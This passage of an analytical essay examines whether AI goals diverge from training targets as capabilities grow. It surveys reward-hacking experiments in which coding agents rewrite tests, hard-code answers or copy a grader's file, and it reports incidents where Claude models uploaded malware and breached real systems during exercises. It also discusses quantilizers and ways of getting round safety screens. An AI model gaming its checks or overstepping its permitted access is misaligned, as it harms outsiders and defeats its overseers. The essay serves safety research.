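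The AI researcher Leo Gao replies that the breeder differs from the birds because the breeder's taste comes first and the moths' fitness follows from it. In nature, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce, and selection switches to another colour when that one helps more. Survival and reproduction stay constant throughout, so it is reasonable to call them the target. Gao adds that, in any case, the argument doesn't require a single fixed target, only drives that once led to certain results and now lead to different ones.

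Sotala accepts this weaker argument, that the purpose behind a drive no longer constrains the drive once conditions change, but rejects the stronger argument that human history gives us good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart so far from its training that it becomes unrecognisable.

As another critic replied, infanticide is also a poor substitute for contraception because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of energy. Modern contraception spares women both, so it is a new option and not just a more comfortable version of an old one.

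Redefining the target makes the gap disappear too easily. If we define the target of selection as exactly the drives it produced, people can't fail to pursue what they were selected for, whatever they do. But someone who trains a medical AI wants patients to recover, and if the AI learned to seek the patients' approval instead, it wouldn't help that the AI pursued approval consistently. Sotala's point is more useful as a warning about how to choose comparisons. Rewarding an AI for honesty may be more like selecting humans for loving their children, which they still do, than like selecting them for an abstract quantity they had never heard of.

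### Is evolution like training an AI?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks that evolution differs too much from gradient descent to serve as evidence about it. Selection changes genes, which help build a brain and its sources of pleasure and pain, and the brain then learns most of its behaviour during its lifetime. Gradient descent repeatedly and directly adjusts the weights that produce an AI's behaviour, so it has far more control over the details of that behaviour.

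Pope also argues that the best guide to an AI's later conduct is the behaviour that training reinforced, not some "true goal" of training. In reinforcement learning, reward determines how strongly an update reinforces whatever the AI has just done. Pope gives the example of a simulated mouse that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When researchers moved the cheese, the mouse kept going to the upper right, as it had practised, and so failed to get the cheese.

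This makes behaviour easier to predict for anyone who knows the training history well. But the trainers in the example still don't get their cheese, and an AI that can invent new options will eventually have to choose among things it never encountered in training.

The differences Pope lists affect how large a mismatch to expect. *Thou Art Godshatter* attributes the human mismatch largely to the limits of evolution. Selection couldn't redesign a brain from scratch, and it couldn't attach a motive to the concept of fitness because early brains had no such concept. Neither limit applies in the same way to language models, which learn concepts such as honesty early. Developers can also watch for bad results and adjust the training, which is why Paul Christiano prefers a comparison with selective breeding.

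The best defence of the analogy is that it requires only one similarity between natural selection and gradient descent: neither can separate motives that lead to the same behaviour in training. Greater control over behaviour may reduce this problem but doesn't remove it. Having the right concept isn't enough either. People have understood natural selection for more than a century, and almost none of them responded by trying to maximise their fitness. But their drives were already in place when they learned about it, so their example is weak evidence about a system that acquires the concept before its drives form.

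### How far can one species support a general law?

Other animals respond to superstimuli but rarely invent them, so humans are the only clear case of a species with learned or evolved drives that has hugely expanded its own options. One case is very weak evidence of how often the gap grows in such circumstances. If you began by treating every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and then saw the gap grow in one randomly chosen case, you could be 95% confident only that the true frequency was between about 16% and 99%. Humans also weren't randomly chosen, and AI systems differ from them in all the ways that Pope describes.

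One case can support a general law if we understand the mechanism well enough to see that it would operate elsewhere. Human history supports part of the argument in this way. It shows that a process that selects only for results can produce drives that aren't aimed at its target. It also shows that the difference may be almost invisible until those who have the drives gain the power to act on them in new ways, as happened in humans without any new drives.

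Human history gives much less reason to think that new options usually favour the substitute, because they have affected different human drives in very different ways. Parents who wanted their children to live used their new powers to develop vaccines and better medical care. According to the United Nations, deaths of children under five fell below five million in 2023, for the first time in recent history, and world life expectancy reached 73.3 years in 2024, 8.4 years more than in 1995. Gao mentions the eradication of smallpox as a case where old drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death led to unprecedented behaviour. Sotala replies that our distant ancestors would have understood the achievement and probably cheered.

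A fair assessment of the human evidence should include these successes as well as candy bars and contraception. In each success, people cared about something close to what selection favoured, such as a living child, and no invention satisfied them better than the real thing. When they cared about something that had only accompanied what selection favoured, such as a sweet taste, technology could provide it without the other, although the body's other signals still limited how far people pursued it.

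## What do experiments and incidents with AI systems show?

"More capable" can mean three things in an experiment with AI. An AI may search harder among the options it already has, for example by writing a hundred answers and keeping the one with the best score. It may be a model with more weights, which usually makes it better at finding and carrying out complicated plans. Or it may be able to take more actions, for example because it has a new tool or access to the internet.

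Only experiments that add possible actions directly test whether the gap grows, because they can enlarge the option set S without changing the AI's drives U. Searching harder through the same options doesn't change S. A larger model may be able to do things that a smaller one can't, but each is trained separately, so U may change along with S.

In most of these experiments, the proxy is a score researchers use to train or select the AI, and the target is a second measure they hold back. An AI is *reward hacking* when it gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what its trainers wanted.

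### Traffic, insulin and an Atari game

In an early study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied capability in all three ways. They wrote nine flawed rewards for agents in four simulated settings: driving some of the cars on a highway, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and measured how well they did by the true reward. Their main experiment varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

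| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards high average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No | |
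| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | |
| Diabetes | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly at a particular size. In one traffic task, an agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge, so testing only those would have given little warning that larger ones would learn to stop on the ramp. Stopping raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it made the average commute longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

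Some of these failures are less worrying than others. In the diabetes case, the larger networks reduced the patient's health risk. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true target was the expected bill of a patient who can't easily afford insulin. In Riverraid, when the proxy penalised shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more of the true reward.

The Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth movement did no harm as networks grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, which is a form of harder search, the true reward rose for a while and then fell.

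Their test of additional actions comes closest to the claim about a growing gap. In the traffic simulation, they rounded each acceleration the agent chose to the nearest multiple of some step, then made the step smaller to give the agent finer control of its cars, while keeping the network the same size. With finer control, the true reward fell and the proxy reward stayed about the same.

The level therefore fell as the options grew, but not quite for the reason Yudkowsky and Soares give. They expect new options to attract an AI because they satisfy its drives better, but these agents got no more proxy reward than before. Perhaps the old and new ways of driving earned about the same proxy reward, and the new ones happened to be worse for commuters. Better information had a similar effect in the epidemic simulation, where more testing for infection left the proxy reward about the same and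 slightly lowered the true reward. These are single experiments in small simulations, and finer control of a car is very different from a new invention.

### Searching harder

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can optimise a language model against a reward model before the results get worse. Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

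They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning on the proxy's scores, and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised model, these curves fit the change in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

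The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces them. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and loses all its gain at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve loses all its gain at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it later predicted the results with up to 60,000.

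So harder search can lower the level even without new actions. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. In their experiments, larger reward models and more training data raised the peak and weakened the later decline. They also warn that their language models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

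Later studies have extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, then roughly

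$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation can't bring further gains, because the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are better. More data raises the maximum gain very slowly. By this formula, doubling it means raising M to its fourth power, for instance from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted very well.

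The benefit of larger reward models is less reliable outside controlled experiments. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight publicly available reward models on pairs containing a good answer and one written to exploit typical weaknesses. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, and the largest, with 20 billion weights, did worse than several much smaller ones. The models also differed in training, so this doesn't contradict the results of Gao and colleagues, who changed only the size.

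Coding agents, which write and test programs with little human help, are a more recent example of harder search. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents 30 tasks, from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that used the features together, which the written instructions also required. The paper measures reward hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the two sets of tests.

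Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the tests they could see. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how it searched for improvements. One program that was supposed to be a compiler was a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests. Giving the agents more rounds of revision didn't close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

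### Larger models

Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights. They had expected the larger model's gold score to peak sooner, but both peaked after about the same amount of optimisation, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both models. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but only because it started out better. Since the comparison covered only two sizes, it is weak evidence that size doesn't matter.

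*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar comparison with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. A weak AI grader checked the models' answers to medical questions against a list of criteria, and a panel of other AI graders provided a more trustworthy score. The larger models got higher scores from the panel. But as training went on, the weak grader gave credit for more and more criteria that the panel marked as unmet, and this happened at a similar rate at all three sizes.

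In some other studies, larger or stronger models hack less. Zhao and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge had smaller gaps on the hidden tests, though even the strongest had one. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports its lowest hacking rate, 11.9%, for the largest model (32 billion weights) trained with a better reward and clean data.

Stronger models may get better results without having better drives. An agent's program can pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones because the agent didn't care about the instructions or because it couldn't write a better program. Zhao and colleagues count both cases as reward hacking. Each of their tasks comes with a program that passes every test, so a perfect score is possible, but the agent may not be able to achieve it. If the agent couldn't have written a better program, its shortfall is zero,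 because it had no better option.

The kind of training may matter more than a model's size. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, practical computer tasks that they could do properly or cheat on. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design, size and initial training as R1-Zero, cheated 0.6% of the time. R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on examples to imitate. Size can't explain the difference between these two models, but reinforcement learning may not be the only cause, since the whole of their later training differed.

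There is little sign that size alone makes language models' results worse by their trainers' standards. Larger models tend to do more of what people want, though they still exploit any remaining flaws in the scoring. Pan and colleagues' agents followed a different pattern, perhaps because they learned only from the flawed reward, whereas a language model has already learned a lot from human text.

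### Opening and closing options

Once a language model is trained, researchers can change the set of actions available to it, S, without retraining it. Its drives stay the same, so this is a cleaner test than giving the AI finer control in the traffic simulation. Most such experiments remove options.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives coding agents tasks they can't solve honestly, so any agent that passes the tests must have cheated. When agents could read and edit the test files, some rewrote the tests. Hiding the files reduced successful cheating to almost zero. Making the files read-only stopped the rewriting, but agents could still write code that treated the test cases specially.

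On tasks that do have honest solutions, Thaman found that closing off shortcuts lowered the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, and the models completed just as many tasks correctly. In one task, a model had to extract certain records from a long log file, which takes about eight steps. o3 found a file that belonged to the grader, copied the answers and finished in two steps. Once Thaman removed the folder containing that file, o3 did the task properly.

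The o3 case resembles the earlier model in which an agent switches to sucralose once it is cheaper than honey. Two other findings support that comparison. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played Wordle on a computer that also held a file containing the solution. The better the researchers hid the file, the less often models used it. Two of the five models cheated every time when the file was in plain view and never when it was even slightly harder to find. In Thaman's benchmark, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, where the honest route took more work.

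Larger programs may also add options, because there are more ways for them to pass the visible tests without working properly. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000. But larger programs are also harder to write, so this trend doesn't separate the effect of new options from that of greater difficulty. Program size also explained only about a fifth of the variation.

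These experiments are good evidence that a model with fixed drives can serve its trainers worse when it has more options. They are much weaker evidence of how often that would happen outside a test. Researchers planted most of the shortcuts to see whether models would take them, so the shortcuts aren't a fair sample of new options. Even with shortcuts available, the models in Thaman's benchmark usually did the work honestly. Some added options were also useful. In *ImpossibleBench*, agents did worse on the ordinary, solvable versions of the tasks when they couldn't see the tests.

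### Do capable models fail consistently?

The argument for a growing gap assumes that an AI reliably takes the options its drives rank highest. An AI that fails erratically would do damage of a less systematic kind. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same question many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

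Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. A model can become more incoherent and still improve. For example, if bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance from 0.20 to 0.08, the total error drops from 0.40 to 0.10, but incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

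Hägele and colleagues tested several models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their failures became. On easy questions, the failures of larger models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although this last trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

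That conclusion applies best when the training objective is right. Nearly all their tasks had clear correct answers, and they don't think the objectives were seriously flawed. They worry that with a flawed objective, the consistent part of the error would come to make up most of it, because a more capable model would pursue that objective more accurately. The argument for a growing gap is about flawed objectives, so their results count against it only to the extent that training gives AIs roughly the right drives.

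*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) offers a little evidence that larger models are more consistent. The researchers took models with deliberately implanted bad habits and trained them to behave more consistently. In models with 7 to 20 billion weights, this training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. In models with 70 billion, it never reduced reward hacking, which instead went up. The researchers suggest that larger models may carry out their hacks more coherently, which would make the habit harder to disturb, but they had only ten runs of each kind at that size.

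### When test models reached the real internet

In 2026, several AI models turned out to have options that their testers hadn't meant to give them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four such incidents in September. In each, a Claude model was doing a cybersecurity exercise that required breaking into a target machine and retrieving a secret. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access to the real internet. The model and the exercise were the same as in a sealed test, so these incidents come close to a natural experiment on what happens when a model gains options.

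In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public site where programmers get code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably belonging to security firms that scan new uploads. One system leaked its login details, which the model used to get into a real company's database. In a second incident, Claude Opus 4.7 realised it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In a third, an unreleased research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it worked out that the system was real. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after trying to abandon the exercise. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incident as severe.

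Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents it covered as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses it had received during the incident, one at a time, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps.

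Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from points just before it did harm and changed what it had seen. At one of these points, stronger signs that the internet was real made the model acknowledge this more often, up from about 11% of runs to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same as before. Only telling it directly that the target was a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software as planned, and it still looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs. A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped it 90% of the time if that was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if it had taken three more steps since.

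A false description of the test probably isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

More capable models did not always do more harm. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer and more capable Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic thinks that differences in training probably explain part of this, including its decision not to train Mythos 5 on some exercises in respecting limits. The percentages are rough because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The two newest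 models also did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

This behaviour looks much more like reckless pursuit of the assigned task than like alien preferences. Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond solving the exercise, and none of them tried to hide what they had done. Mythos 5 mostly stopped when it could no longer deny that its target was real, which suggests that it had some aversion to harming outsiders, but too little to make it look at the evidence honestly. A strange long-term goal could still produce the same behaviour if finishing tasks served that goal. Anthropic based its judgement about motives partly on what the models wrote about their reasons, although it also examined their internal activity.

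The incidents fit part of the argument for a growing gap. The testers wanted a solution that harmed nobody outside the exercise. In a sealed test, a model that cares only about the solution does as well as one that also cares about outsiders. The difference appears only when real outsiders are within reach. But Mythos 5 used its new options to do its assigned task, not to get a substitute it liked better.

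An incident at OpenAI may come closer to the pursuit of a proxy. Agents that were supposed to stay isolated attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the evaluation organisation METR concluded that the agents were trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

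## Does the gap stay small if the AI screens options rather than maximising?

The argument for a growing gap assumes that an AI takes whichever option its drives rank highest. People often choose differently. An honest salesperson rules out lies, then chooses among the remaining pitches on other grounds, such as which is most likely to close the sale. Honesty here is a screen, a test that each pitch passes or fails, rather than something the salesperson tries to maximise.

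Carlsmith argues that much of the safety of advanced AI could come from screens like this. He finds it quite plausible that current methods produce AIs with strange drives. But developers can aim for an AI that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, without having to build one whose long-term goals they would trust with the whole future. Such an AI needs to recognise which actions to reject, but it doesn't need to want the same future as its trainers.

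### Recognising a cat and making the most cat-like image

A program that detects cats in photos has a different concept of a cat than we do, since carefully altered images can fool it that wouldn't fool a person. It may still label most new photos correctly, including kinds of photo missing from its training.

Now suppose someone uses the same program to find the most cat-like of all possible images. The search will favour any pattern that the program scores too highly, so the winning image may look nothing like a cat. A concept may therefore be accurate enough to sort unfamiliar cases but too inaccurate to maximise.

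Carlsmith offers this as an intuition and is unsure how to test it. If you ask a current AI to draw the most cat-like image possible, it draws a reasonable cat. Carlsmith leans towards a harsher test, which adjusts an image step by step to raise the AI's confidence that it contains a cat. An agent may not know what would best satisfy its own concept, just as people may not know what would taste best to them.

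Screening can be much safer than maximising. Suppose an AI's screen passes 500 options, including a harmful one that it should have rejected but scores highest. An AI that maximises the screen's score will take the harmful option. An AI that picks the most useful passing option will take it only if it is also the most useful of the 500. If usefulness is unrelated to the screen's mistake, the chance of that is 1 in 500.

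But whether screening wrongly passes an option may well be related to how much reason the AI has to want it. A salesperson who screens out lies could still use a misleading pitch they don't recognise as a lie, and that pitch could close more sales than any honest one. Screening keeps the gap small only if the options it wrongly passes aren't the ones the AI has most reason to want.

### Schmonesty

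To show how an imperfect screen could be good enough, Carlsmith imagines two AIs that are identical except that one cares about honesty and the other about "schmonesty". This invented concept leads to honest behaviour throughout training and testing but departs from honesty in some other cases. The second AI isn't pretending to be honest, because schmonesty has given the same answers as honesty in every case it has met.

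Suppose an honest AI is safe partly because it won't lie even to gain power. It also doesn't look for technically true statements that would let it take over, build a second AI to lie for it, or become obsessed with avoiding any chance that its words might count as a lie. Carlsmith suggests that such an AI might still be safe if its honesty were replaced with schmonesty, a different value that matched honesty in training. Schmonesty may also match honesty in the particular unfamiliar situations where a lie would be dangerous.

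People's concepts of honesty differ too. Bob and Sally might agree about nearly all ordinary cases but disagree about some outlandish hypotheticals. If you trust Sally to be honest in some unusual situation, that difference is a reason to be less sure about Bob, but not a reason to expect him to lie.

Schmonesty would cause a catastrophe only if it differed from honesty in a situation where the AI could do great harm, and if that difference led the AI to do the harm rather than something merely odd. Carlsmith's main complaint is that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't do enough to establish either point. It argues that an AI's drives won't generalise perfectly, and then treats any imperfection as fatal.

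Even an AI that maximised schmonesty might be harmless. The most "schmonest" available action could be very strange, but an AI wouldn't normally have to take over the world to perform it. By contrast, power helps with almost any long-term goal.

So an AI might disagree with its trainers in many unfamiliar cases while the shortfall stayed small. This is a good objection to the claim that strange drives must lead to disaster. Carlsmith points out that trained models often handle unfamiliar inputs well, and that nobody has argued in detail that slightly wrong screening criteria usually lead to dangerous power-seeking. But this gives only limited reassurance, because nobody has shown that such criteria usually avoid that outcome.

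### Drawing from a trusted distribution

The "quantilizer", which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented in 2016, has a similar aim and comes with a mathematical guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, for example everything a person could do in the same position, weighted by how likely the person would be to do it. The quantilizer ranks these actions by U, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random according to the original weights. If q is 1, it imitates the person. As q approaches 0, it picks whichever of the person's possible actions has the highest U.

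Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out why this limits harm. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions that the quantilizer keeps had a total probability of q, and their new probabilities must add up to 1. Each of them therefore becomes 1/q times as likely as before, while the rest drop to zero. (An action on the boundary may gain less.) So for every action

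$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let c(a) be the harm that an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If q is 0.01 and a person in the same position would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer will do so at most one time in ten thousand.

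Suppose that exactly one of a million equally likely actions is disastrous and that, in the worst case, U ranks it highest. A maximiser will take it. A quantilizer that picks at random from the 10,000 actions with the highest U has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking it. This limit holds however badly U measures harm, and designers don't need to know which action is dangerous. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among methods that limit harm in this way.

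A quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. This is stronger protection than the KL penalty, which Kwa and colleagues showed still lets a language model make some very rare outputs enormously more likely.

The random choice matters too, because an agent that accepted any option above some level of U might reach that level by building a second AI that maximises U. A quantilizer would rarely do this if people rarely do.

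### The price of the guarantee

The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If one in fifty actions drawn from it were disastrous, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 could cause a disaster every time. Human behaviour is a reasonable starting point for tasks people already do, but nobody has a record of how people behave with options that only a far more capable AI could create. Treating all outcomes as equally likely isn't a safe alternative. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) studies quantilizers with this kind of uniform base, among other agents.

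The limit also covers only a single draw. Over 10,000 separate decisions, a one in ten thousand risk per decision adds up to a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with about 1% for the person. A series of connected steps can be worse. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps, and a person has a one in ten chance of taking each one. The person will complete the plan about one time in a million. A quantilizer with a q of 0.1 at each step could complete it every time, if U always ranked the harmful step highest. Designers could have the quantilizer choose a whole plan in one draw, but they would then need a distribution of whole plans that they trust.

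Safety also limits how useful a quantilizer can be. If U has a standard normal distribution across the trusted actions, the average U of the top 1% is about 2.7, while an agent that takes the best of a million options can expect about 4.9. Lowering q raises the quantilizer's average U but also loosens the limit on harm, which doubles each time q is halved.

More importantly, a quantilizer never takes an action that the trusted distribution leaves out. In the earlier food example, a quantilizer that drew on ancestral diets would avoid the sucralose drink but also miss the honeyed fat. The level of the target it achieved wouldn't collapse as the option set grew, but its shortfall from the best available option would still widen, because it would never choose the new options that delivered more of the target.

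Finally, the guarantee depends on what U leaves out. Carey writes an action's true performance as U plus an unknown part I, and supposes that I averages at least −k across the trusted actions. If I can never be positive, as when U leaves out only harms, then

$$\text{expected performance} \ge \mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

where the expected value is for the quantilizer's choice. If I can be positive, hidden benefits can mask hidden harms. Suppose I is +100 for half of the trusted actions and −100 for the other half. The average is zero, so the distribution looks harmless, but a quantilizer with a q of 0.5 might keep exactly the harmful half. Carey proves that if I has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

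Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. A car that was supposed to reach a finish line was rewarded for being further to the right, a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a pinball player for a score it could run up by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than agents that maximised the flawed reward. But only the hopping robot, with a q of 0.01, did substantially better than an agent that imitated the demonstrations. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the one task where the theory offered a guarantee. Most of the benefit in these small tests seems to have come from staying close to human behaviour.

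### The nearest unblocked strategy

The main objection to screening is that an agent with a distant goal will look for a way around the screen. If designers forbid its preferred option, it may choose the most similar option they forgot to forbid. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI that aims to make people happy.

At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. Its programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from U whenever the AI administers heroin, so it turns to cocaine, and later to research on a drug that isn't on their list. They forbid it to force any drugs on people. It then considers building a separate machine to force drugs on them, paying humans to do it, and advertising heroin. Once the programmers block all of these, the AI goes back to taking out the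 garbage, and all seems well. Then it becomes too capable for them to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

Arbital gives three conditions for this pattern. The AI must search for whatever achieves its goal, there must be too many similar options for anyone to list, and the designers must be unable to define exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because, if a rule forbids playing in the centre, no other square is almost the centre. Chess fails the third because designers can define winning exactly.

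A larger option set makes the problem worse because it contains more routes to the same result. Suppose a screen catches each harmful route with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. An agent that searches thoroughly needs only one route that the screen misses, and the chance that there is at least one is about 10% with 10 routes, 63% with 100, and nearly 100% with 1,000.

Assuming independence may be too pessimistic, because one screen can detect a feature that many harmful routes share. A test of whether the people affected had consented would stop the forced drugs, the separate machine, the hired helpers and the altered brains, though perhaps not the advertisements. According to Arbital, a few examples probably wouldn't teach an AI a sufficiently general test. The set of poisonous molecules, for example, is extremely complicated, even though a single word describes it. The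 article therefore recommends letting an AI act only within categories that people have actively approved. Like a quantilizer, this gives up good new options along with bad ones.

In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano agreed that an AI built to maximise something subject to a list of exclusions "looks totally doomed", but thought sensible developers would build something else. He preferred an AI that does what people would approve of. The article's author suspected that even this design would end up maximising something over a rich set of options.

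Agents in *ImpossibleBench* behaved similarly, since those that could no longer rewrite their tests could still cheat in another way. But in Thaman's benchmark, o3 did its task properly once the grader's answers were gone. A blocked agent may go back to honest work if that is easier than finding another shortcut.

### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith considers the nearest unblocked strategy one of the biggest problems for this approach, but denies that it comes from strange drives. An AI with a perfectly human concept of honesty could also look for an honest way to take over the world. This supports Carlsmith's case against the book, which blames the strangeness of an AI's drives, but it supports screening less, because even a perfect concept of honesty might not be enough.

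The danger depends on how many routes to power an AI has and how easy they are. Developers can close some of these routes by limiting what the AI can access. If the few that remain are risky, the AI might reject them all because it dislikes the methods or the consequences of failure. Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume that a superintelligence could take over so easily that even a slight desire for power would be enough to make it do so. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor assumption for less advanced AIs, which could still be capable enough to do valuable safety research.

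Carlsmith also hopes that a single drive could both give an AI its goals and limit how it pursues them. Suppose an AI tries to make money only because its instructions tell it to, and the same instructions tell it to obey the law. If its grasp of instructions failed in an unfamiliar situation, it might become less motivated to make money as well as less motivated to obey the law. It would then be less useful, but this is much safer than if it kept pursuing money without regard for the law. Carlsmith concedes that small errors in a concept such as honesty matter more when that concept has to restrain a separate drive towards a long-term result.

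A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts that training will produce such a unified drive. Developers mostly reward AIs for completing tasks, so an AI's planning will probably aim at results, and its scruples will only shallowly constrain that planning. Such an AI may see an operator who can halt the task as an obstacle. In the commenter's view, people follow norms more deeply because they care about what kind of person they are.

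The Claude Mythos 5 incident gives the commenter some support. The model seems to have been somewhat averse to harming real outsiders, but its goal of finishing the task seems to have distorted its judgement of whether they were real. If an AI's goal can bias how it applies its screen, the AI may not need to find an option that would pass an unbiased screen.

Developers must also decide how much weight a rule should have. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are generally a bad idea, because an AI might care about nothing except reducing the tiniest chance of a violation. But if the penalty is finite, a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Suppose a violation reduces U by 100 and lets the AI get 1% more out of its resources. If U is proportional to what the AI gets, a violation with resources of 1,000 gains 10, and the AI obeys. With resources of 1,000,000 it gains 10,000, and the AI breaks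 the rule. If U grows with the logarithm of what the AI gets, a 1% improvement is worth the same at any scale, so greater resources don't weaken the rule.

Carlsmith concludes that strange drives alone don't make catastrophe inevitable, especially in AIs of intermediate capability. An AI only has to behave acceptably in the dangerous situations it meets, and gradual training might keep those situations fairly close to ones it has already seen. But Carlsmith calls it "extremely scary" to rely on powerful AIs with strange and poorly understood drives. He argues that people should try very hard to avoid this, and that one of the main jobs of earlier AIs should be to help find an alternative before anyone builds a superintelligence.

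### Firm rules in practice

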